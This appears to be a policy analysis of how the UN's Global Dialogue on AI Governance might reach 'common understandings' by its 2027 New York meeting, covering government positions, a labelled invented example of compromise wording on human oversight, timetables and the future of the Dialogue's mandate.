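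The draft probably lost many votes because of its sponsor, since European governments have been wary of Russian initiatives since the invasion of Ukraine. But many developing countries did not support it either. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not vote in favour. Some may have disliked the sponsors, and others may have seen no need for a second text while the Co-Chairs were starting their consultations.

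Williams and Cha see the vote as a warning about how decisions are made. Russia could win with 79 votes, but in a negotiation by consensus, the 57 opponents would have been more than enough to stop it.

### Whether capacity-building or safety comes first

Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, called for "capacity before compliance". Germany's minister, Karsten Wildberger, argued that developers must build in safety from the start because nobody can add it at the end. The two positions are compatible because Hafid was talking about what governments must do and Wildberger about how companies should design systems. A text could ask developers to test their models now, and could give poorer governments time and help before they set up their own regulators.

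The harder disagreement is over whether capacity or safety must come first. A government that insists on capacity first could refuse any commitment on safety until someone had paid for its data centres and training, which no donor has promised to do. Putting safety first would let rich countries make access to technology depend on standards that Malawi cannot yet meet. The Group of 77 avoided the capacity-first position in its statement by accepting the principles and asking for support alongside them, which gives the Co-Chairs a better starting point than Indonesia's slogan does.

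Governments also have to decide what "safety" covers. The EU warned that attackers could use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses. The Group of 77 referred to "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI but named no danger specific to the most advanced systems. Governments could agree that AI should be safe without agreeing on testing frontier models, a subject the first Co-Chairs left out of their areas of convergence.

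The United States fits neither camp. It puts adoption first and wants much of the security work done through voluntary cooperation between companies and governments. It would probably resist a UN safety baseline, which the EU might accept, and a UN technology transfer programme, which the Group of 77 would certainly accept.

### Human rights in the text

Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the Geneva statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. They found that the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan, Türkiye or a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. They concluded that jurisdictions disagree on the need for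 a global approach based on human rights.

The count is useful, but not mentioning human rights is weak evidence of opposing them, especially in Japan's case. Uruguay read out the Group's statement, which did not mention human rights, and then included them in its own. Three other members of the Group, India, Indonesia and Mozambique, also mentioned human rights in Geneva. A statement for more than 130 countries contains only what all of them will accept, so the omission may come from a few firm objectors or from a choice to spend the time on development.

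The Russian draft gives further reason for doubt. According to Kommersant, it requires that human rights and fundamental freedoms be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The General Assembly adopted almost the same words by consensus in the American-led resolution of March 2024. If Russia and the United States can both sponsor this language, the Co-Chairs can probably get it into the common understandings.

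Governments will probably disagree over any wording on human rights that goes beyond a general reference. The EU wants international human rights law as the foundation for AI governance, while the Group of 77 asked for "respect for international law" together with "policy space", the freedom to choose national policies. A government that censors its internet could accept a general reference to rights but not a sentence on surveillance. The United States lists human rights among the UN's core missions but would probably object to text that described women's rights in terms of gender. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, asked in Geneva for clear red lines on privacy and the use of people's data, but a text that everyone accepts is unlikely to include them.

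### Whether the UN should do more than host discussion

Some governments want the UN to make decisions or rules. India's minister of state, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called the Dialogue "a deciding forum". Bahrain and the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, are exploring a study for a global AI treaty. Zimbabwe asked for a capacity-building fund, mutual recognition of ethics standards and a pledge to make AI systems interoperable by default.

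European governments were more cautious. The Netherlands wanted national rules to work together on a common basis of rights and safety, but did not want "one rulebook for the world". The United Kingdom saw three jobs for the UN: building shared evidence, maintaining and applying common principles, and helping countries find support.

The Group of 77 wants a more active UN, with the Dialogue as its main platform for turning AI policy into practical help, but it also wants governments at the centre and full respect for sovereignty. Most of its requests concern money and services. Senegal, speaking for an international network on AI capacity-building, welcomed the Secretary-General's proposals for a global fund, a platform to coordinate donors and ways to contribute in kind. All of this would be voluntary, so governments could endorse the fund without contributing to it.

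A more modest agreement might be easier to carry out. Governments could ask UN bodies to work together on AI and make their help easier to find. Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO told the Geneva meeting that the UN had mapped 623 AI initiatives across 66 of its bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body. Such an agreement would meet part of the Group's demand without new rules or much new money, although the United States might still see it as the UN expanding its role.

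Ayalew and colleagues noted that very few governments proposed a forum for dealing with dangers to peace and security. This is partly because governments excluded military AI from the Dialogue, but that does not explain why they proposed so little on civilian systems that could get out of control.

### Open models and access to computing

The resolution lists open-source AI models among the Dialogue's subjects, but neither the Group of 77 nor the EU mentioned them in its Geneva statement. Among individual countries, Pakistan asked for access to open models and for shared computing, while Namibia wanted "responsible open-source AI models that empower innovation without compromising safety" and regional AI hubs. The Netherlands valued open source because it lets citizens see how systems affect their lives.

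Negotiators could probably keep Namibia's phrase almost unchanged because it gives both sides a word they want. It does not specify who decides that a model is too dangerous to release, or what test they should use.

Computing power is harder to share because chips are scarce and expensive, and the United States controls many exports of them. Uganda's minister said Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Business Standard reported that in November the US Commerce Department introduced licences for advanced American AI chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. All five countries belong to the Group of 77. A written promise of "equitable access to computing power" would therefore raise the question of whether the American rule breaks it.

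UN negotiators often avoid such problems by adding that any technology transfer will be "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms". The Group would gain little from that wording, which would require the United States to give up nothing. Shared regional computing centres may offer the Group more, though they would still need chips, most of them designed in America. The EU understands the wish to depend less on foreign suppliers, since it already runs a public network of supercomputers and wants its own AI industry.

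### Is access the easiest subject to agree on?

Ayalew and colleagues think the theme on which governments could make commitments is access to AI technology and the capacity to govern it. They argue that this theme fits the UN's development mandate and recurs throughout the Geneva statements. The EU wants "widely accessible" AI, the United States wants to share the benefits of American AI, and China wants everyone to benefit. Usage figures also show the need. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Geneva meeting that 27% of working-age people in the global North use AI, compared with 15% in the global South, and that the gap is growing.

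Governments mean different things by access to AI. Microsoft counts a country as gaining access when its people use a foreign chatbot. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could become dependent on outside AI, including systems trained on their own national data. The Group of 77 wants the capacity to develop and adapt the technology, which costs far more than a subscription. The American offer does much more to help countries use AI than to help them develop and adapt it. China's insistence on free choice is partly an argument against that offer.

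The November vote is also weak evidence against the claim. Russia's draft promised wider access and still divided the committee, but its sponsors and its approach to the UN's role may have mattered more than what it said about access. The vote shows that a popular subject is not enough to win broad support for a text that governments distrust for other reasons.

Child protection may be a stronger candidate for agreement. The EU called for decisive international action on it, and Strickland listed it among the aims of American policy. Iraq made protecting families and children one of its three pillars for AI governance. Indonesia reported that platforms had deactivated five million accounts in five months under its child-safety rules. G7 leaders had also called for age-appropriate AI systems, according to Tanner and colleagues. Agreement would not require any transfer of chips or money. But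 governments differ on what harms a child. Pakistan spoke of cultural values, and the United States wants to prevent censorship.

Access is still likely to appear in any agreed text, since the Group of 77 could hardly accept one without it. It is the safest subject for a general statement, but child protection looks more promising for a commitment that someone could later check.

### An illustration: one sentence on human oversight

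The wording below is an invented example of how a sentence on human oversight might change. The Group of 77, India and Indonesia all endorsed the principle of human oversight in Geneva.

| Group | Wording it could probably accept | Likely objection from others |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI systems must remain under effective human oversight throughout their life cycle, in line with international human rights law. | The United States would see a global rule, and some developing countries a duty without help. |
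| Group of 77 | AI systems should remain under human oversight, in line with international law and national circumstances, and developing countries should receive the financing and technology to provide it. | Donors would resist an open-ended promise, and the EU would miss human rights. |
| United States | Governments and companies are encouraged to cooperate voluntarily on human oversight of AI systems. | The Group would find no support in it, and the EU no standard. |
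| China | AI should remain under human control, with respect for each country's sovereignty and its free choice of AI products. | The United States would read the last phrase as criticism of its export policy. |
| Small and less-connected states | Countries should introduce human oversight of AI systems in stages, according to their means and with outside help. | The EU would worry that some countries might postpone it indefinitely. |

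A compromise might read, "Human oversight of AI systems is important and should be consistent with international law, including human rights law. Governments encourage voluntary support to help developing countries provide it." This text would keep the reference to human rights law for the EU, mention support for the Group of 77, and include the word "voluntary" for the United States. China and the small states could accept it, though it would leave out China's reference to sovereignty and the small states' gradual timetable.

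The compromise would also remove most of the practical content. It replaces "must" with "is important", drops the words "effective" and "throughout their life cycle", and now only encourages financing. It also no longer specifies what oversight means. In Geneva, Pakistan's minister had distinguished between a person who makes the decision with AI's help, one who supervises the system, and one who carries final legal responsibility. Under the compromise, a bank could claim human oversight because an employee clicks "approve" on hundreds of automated loan refusals a day without reading them.

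The Co-Chairs could try to keep some of the sentence's force by narrowing it to something like "A person should be able to review and reverse an AI system's decision to refuse someone a public benefit." This version would cover far fewer cases, but anyone could check whether a country does it. It would also look much more like a rule, and the United States has promised to resist rules.

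## From the first consultation to the 2027 meeting and review

Williams and Cha are still collecting governments' views, so negotiations over the wording have yet to begin. They have 199 days between their appointment and the opening of the New York meeting, seven weeks less than the first co-chairs had. In that time they must prepare a programme and make progress on an agreement among governments.

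### Preparations since October

The new Co-Chairs have made up some of the lost time by starting early. On 12 November, Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation described them as shaping a roadmap for the months ahead. They had held their first consultation by 22 November, when Edaily reported on it, at most 37 days after their appointment. The first Co-Chairs, López and Tammsaar, took at least two months to hold theirs. The new pair have at least 162 days between their first consultation and their meeting, while the first pair had at most 186.

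About 100 people attended that consultation, which is few for an agreement among 193 governments. Even if each had represented a different country, almost half of the UN's members would have been absent. The Co-Chairs will need to seek out the missing governments, because a government that first sees the text in the final weeks is more likely to object to it.

Much of the practical work has yet to start. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue promises an online portal for written submissions and regional consultations before each yearly meeting. In late November it gave no 2027 dates for either and said that registration details would follow. Most participants from developing countries will need an American visa, so late registration could keep some away.

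The UN was already accepting donations to help people from developing countries attend. It lists four contributors for the Geneva meeting: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. Neither Co-Chair's government is among them. South Korea could pay for some of the travel to New York to show that it is serious about sharing the benefits of AI.

The support staff may also change. The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO coordinated the Geneva meeting. The other two members of the joint secretariat, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office, are based in New York and may do more in 2027. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will inherit the proposals for a Global Fund for AI and a child safety pledge but may have other priorities.

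### The calendar up to the review

The last column of the table gives rough projected dates for the remaining steps, based on the number of days between each step and the meeting in the first pair's timetable. The Co-Chairs have not announced these dates.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Distance from the meeting | Equivalent date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft note on themes and structure | 1 April | 96 days before | 27 January |
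| Deadline for written submissions | 30 April | 67 days before | 25 February |
| Call for people to lead thematic discussions | 13 May | 54 days before | 10 March |
| Co-Chairs' letter on the choice of leaders | 8 June | 28 days before | 5 April |
| Release of the Scientific Panel's report | 1 July | 5 days before | 28 April |
| Co-Chairs' summary | 8 September | 63 days after | 6 July |

If they follow this pattern, Williams and Cha would have to propose themes in late January, about nine weeks after the first consultation, with the New Year break in between. They could propose them later and shorten the steps that follow, but stakeholders had already complained about late information before Geneva.

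If the Panel's next annual report again comes out five days before the meeting, it will be too late to influence the choice of themes. The Panel has also started to publish thematic briefs, which could reach the Co-Chairs sooner.

UN agencies will also contribute evidence. When governments reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society in 2025 (WSIS+20), they asked the UN's working group on AI to map the support available for building AI skills and institutions, identify gaps, and report to the Dialogue. The group's early figures, given in the UN transcript of the closing day in Geneva, show 508 AI tools and 498 research products but only 152 entries in the category that includes training. A fuller report in May could give governments something specific to agree on, such as more training and fewer new tools.

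The high-level review of the Global Digital Compact comes after the meeting. The UN General Assembly placed the review in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year. The resolution does not name a month, but De Mooij gives September as the scheduled date. Tanner and colleagues wrote that the review coincides with the Dialogue's May session, but May 2027 is before the 82nd session opens.

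If the review took place in May, the Co-Chairs would have to finish the common understandings before or during the Dialogue. A September review gives them about four more months, so they can use what they hear in New York. But if their summary takes nine weeks, as the first one did, it will appear in early July, only two months before the review.

The Assembly will have a different President at the review, and different ambassadors may lead the talks. They will find the common understandings easier to use if the text is clear to people who did not take part in the consultations.

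### What form the common understandings could take

A negotiated text would carry the most political weight but take the longest. Governments took 160 days to get from the zero draft of resolution 79/325 to its adoption. At that pace, a draft that the Co-Chairs sent out in mid-January would be ready in late June. The common understandings could be much shorter than the resolution, which would save time, but agreement could be harder to reach because delegations would be arguing about AI governance itself, while much of the resolution concerned how to run two new bodies.

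The Co-Chairs would then have to decide whether to send the text to the Assembly for adoption. Any government could ask for a vote there, as the United States did on the members of the Panel, so a text that diplomats had softened for months to reach consensus could still end in a divided vote. To avoid this, the Co-Chairs could attach the agreed text to a letter to the Assembly's President. It would carry less weight than an adopted text, but negotiators at the review could copy its wording into their own document.

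A list of agreed points would be easier to finish. Governments could drop one disputed point without reopening the others, and the Co-Chairs could begin with the four areas of convergence from Geneva. But each delegation could add its own priority until the list covered everything. The resolution already lists seven subjects without ranking them, so a list of priorities that repeated all seven would add nothing.

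The Co-Chairs could guard against this by limiting the list to perhaps five points and asking who would carry out each one. Some would need no new mandate. In paragraph 9 of the resolution, the Assembly already encourages UN agencies to consider what the Dialogue contributes when they plan their work on AI skills and institutions. If governments agreed that training should come first, those agencies could act on it within their existing budgets.

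Williams and Cha could also write a paper in their own name. They would almost certainly finish it, but it would look much like the summary they already have to write, and it would be hard to present as the result of consultations "to agree" on something. It would be most useful alongside a list of agreed points, to explain where governments had nearly agreed and what still divided them.

The Assembly asked governments to reach agreement in the consultations under paragraph 8, which are separate from the two-day Dialogue meeting. Opponents of a negotiated text can quote the UN, which states that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum" and ends with a summary so that countries can take part without the constraints of formal negotiation. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* likewise describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum whose outputs are summaries and contributions to other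 UN processes. Both descriptions fit the two-day meeting well enough. The Co-Chairs can make the distinction between the meeting and the consultations easier to defend by keeping all drafting out of the May meeting.

Camelli and de Mooij made the most ambitious proposal in January 2026, before the Geneva meeting. They suggested that the Dialogue work towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", with annexes setting out specific pieces of work. The Scientific Panel would help develop one annex, a common framework for testing frontier AI. They wanted the UN to move from scattered efforts to carrying out a shared plan.

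This would take the Co-Chairs well beyond their task. Governments can agree in one sentence that testing is a priority, but a testing framework has to specify which systems to test, for which dangers, and what result counts as a failure. The proposal would also give the Panel an unfamiliar role, since the Panel's mandate is to assess existing research without prescribing policy. A more realistic version would name testing advanced systems as a priority in 2027 and leave the method to the "further discussions" the Assembly mentioned in paragraph 8.

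A short list of agreed points, with a paper by the Co-Chairs on the remaining differences, seems to suit the available time best. It would let governments record agreement on training or child protection even if they remained divided on testing. The Co-Chairs could still expand the list into a fuller text if the talks went better than expected.

### One track or two for governments and stakeholders

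Only governments can agree on the common understandings, so stakeholders cannot be full partners in the final stage. But the Co-Chairs can decide how long the two groups work together before then. They could invite stakeholders to the early consultations, publish each draft for comment, and restrict only the final negotiations to governments. Or they could collect stakeholders' views separately, in writing and at a hearing, and hold government-only meetings from the start.

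The text would improve if delegates, companies and civil society groups worked on it together for longer. If delegates want to promise that people can appeal against automated decisions, a company can tell them what records it would need to keep, and a civil society group can tell them why people rarely appeal. Small missions without AI specialists would gain the most from hearing such advice directly. But some delegates would speak less openly about their country's weaknesses in front of companies that hope to sell to it. Governments that want states to come first might also object before the talks reached any substantive issues.

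Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs Procedural Recommendations* (2026), an April letter from civil society groups to the first Co-Chairs, points to the advisory group of the Internet Governance Forum and the informal sounding board of the WSIS+20 review as models. The sounding board helped the ambassadors who led that review consult stakeholders, while governments kept control of the text. Cha could ask Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya about it. Lokaale was one of those ambassadors and, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), gave opening remarks beside Cha at the meeting their missions co-hosted.

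A sounding board would suit paragraph 8, because it would give stakeholders a regular way to contribute without a seat in the final talks. But a small group would speak for thousands of organisations, and those outside it could feel excluded, so the Co-Chairs would still need open written submissions.

They would also need to explain what they had done with the contributions. Global Partners Digital rates the Dialogue as only partly open because civil society faces "medium barriers" to meaningful participation. The UN's own definition of inclusion is demanding, since it covers both a chance to contribute and a chance to see those contributions "reflected in outcomes". The first round drew 1,532 submissions, too many to expect a reply to each, but the Co-Chairs could publish a short table showing why each of the main proposals did or did not reach the draft.

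### Old clusters or new themes

Williams and Cha do not have to keep the four thematic clusters from Geneva. The UN decides the format of each Dialogue separately, and it describes the clusters as a practical way to organise discussion without reopening the seven subjects in the resolution.

There are good reasons to keep the same clusters. De Mooij notes that the first Co-Chairs had to design them carefully to keep all governments on board, so new ones could reopen the debate and take up weeks. Keeping them would also let governments compare the discussions in New York with those in Geneva. The AI Partnership Hub, the platform for voluntary projects, is also organised by cluster, and it displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives during the first round.

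But the clusters were a way to divide two days of speaking time, and the new Co-Chairs need to find priorities. If they keep the old clusters, the safety of advanced systems could again get only half a session. Public debate has also changed since the first Co-Chairs drew them up in April 2026. In September, de Mooij wrote for the Center on International Cooperation that leading researchers and technology executives were openly disagreeing over whether AI development should slow down.

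The Co-Chairs could keep the four titles and set one or two narrow questions under each. A question for the safety cluster might be how a country with few experts can check a foreign AI system before its hospitals use it. One for the cluster on divides might be which kinds of training have helped regulators do their jobs. Civil society groups similarly asked in their letter for sessions on specific topics drawn from the consultations. Narrow questions would also be easy to replace each year. One panellist in Geneva, who works with AI companies, warned that rules for AI could be out of date by the time governments finished discussing them.

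Choosing the questions would remain hard. Another Geneva panellist suggested starting with the communities that AI affects most and that face the highest risks. This would favour child protection, a theme in the first Co-Chairs' summary that de Mooij also singled out for closer cooperation. It would help less with dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, such as losing control of an advanced system, because no community can yet report on them.

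If the leaders of the neighbouring 2027 science and technology forum agreed to cover research partnerships and technical skills, the Dialogue would have more time for subjects that governments find harder. The Co-Chairs would then have to make sure that the forum's conclusions reached the consultations, since the resolution does not provide for this.

### Using the Scientific Panel's evidence

De Mooij's main proposal is that the new Co-Chairs use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the meeting. The idea has some support among diplomats. At the February meeting that Cha's mission co-hosted, participants widely agreed that the UN should provide a shared evidence base for collective action.

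The Assembly has already provided a way to do this before May. The Panel's co-chairs may report on their work to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. If Rahman scheduled one of these sessions for early 2027, delegations could question Bengio and Ressa before starting on a text. Every member state could attend, and the session would require no new procedure.

The evidence would help most where governments disagree about facts. For example, delegations might disagree about whether safety tests made in English work equally well in other languages. The Panel has already found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Governments could accept that finding and move on to discussing who should pay for better tests.

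It would help less with choosing between priorities. The Panel can report how many people lack access to AI and how often a safeguard fails, but no measurement can determine which problem governments should fund first, because that depends on what they value and who bears the cost. If the Co-Chairs presented a ranking as a scientific finding, delegations that disliked it would have a reason to attack the Panel.

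The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members and might reject a sentence it otherwise agrees with because it cites the Panel. The Co-Chairs could avoid this by using the Panel's findings to prepare for the talks without naming the Panel in the agreed text. Fuller disclosure of the Panel's funding and its members' interests before May would also make the evidence easier to use.

Closer ties could also harm the Panel. The Co-Chairs can suggest a subject for a thematic brief but cannot order one. If briefs began to appear whenever negotiators needed support for a position, governments would soon treat the Panel as a participant in the talks. The Co-Chairs could reduce this risk by making their suggestions public and asking open questions. For example, they could ask what is known about how AI companions affect children, rather than request evidence in favour of a particular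 rule.

### Paragraph 12 and the Dialogue's future

In paragraph 12, the Assembly left the future of both bodies to the Compact review, where it "may" decide whether to continue their terms of reference, the rules that define what they do. The Assembly does not have to decide, and governments did not specify what happens if it doesn't.

On one reading, the Dialogue continues after 2027. In paragraph 5, the Assembly decided to convene it "annually" and set no final year. In paragraph 6, it named host events for 2026 and 2027 but said the Dialogue would "initially" take place alongside them, which implies later meetings. The UN also calls the Dialogue a recurring annual mechanism.

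The other reading is that the mandate expires unless the Assembly renews it. A decision on "continuation" would seem unnecessary if the Dialogue continued anyway. Some specialists appear to read the resolution this way, since participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised expected only one more meeting. De Mooij also writes about what the Dialogue might become beyond its "current mandate".

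The first reading is stronger, because a yearly meeting with no end date normally continues until the body that created it decides otherwise. The terms of the Panel's 40 experts also support this reading, since they run to early 2029, well past the review. It would be odd for the Panel's mandate to end before those terms do only because governments had failed to discuss it.

Even so, the UN would have to choose a host event for a third Dialogue, and the next President would have to appoint two Co-Chairs. The rotation points to Geneva in 2028, and paragraph 7 allows the President to appoint the Co-Chairs without another resolution. If the President did not appoint them in the autumn of 2027, they would have little time to prepare, and the Dialogue could lapse in practice even though its mandate remained in force.

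Opponents would struggle to end the Dialogue. If it continues by default, they would need the Assembly to decide to stop it. If it needs renewal, its supporters probably have the votes, judging by the 117 governments that approved the Panel's members. Its future purpose is less certain. Once governments reopen the terms of reference, the Group of 77 could ask again for regular negotiated outcomes, and the United States could try to narrow the UN's role.

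The common understandings will affect that argument. If governments produce a short text that UN agencies and ministries can use, supporters of a stronger Dialogue will be able to cite it as an example. If the consultations fail, some governments will conclude that the Dialogue should only host discussion, while others will blame the lack of time and ask for a longer mandate.
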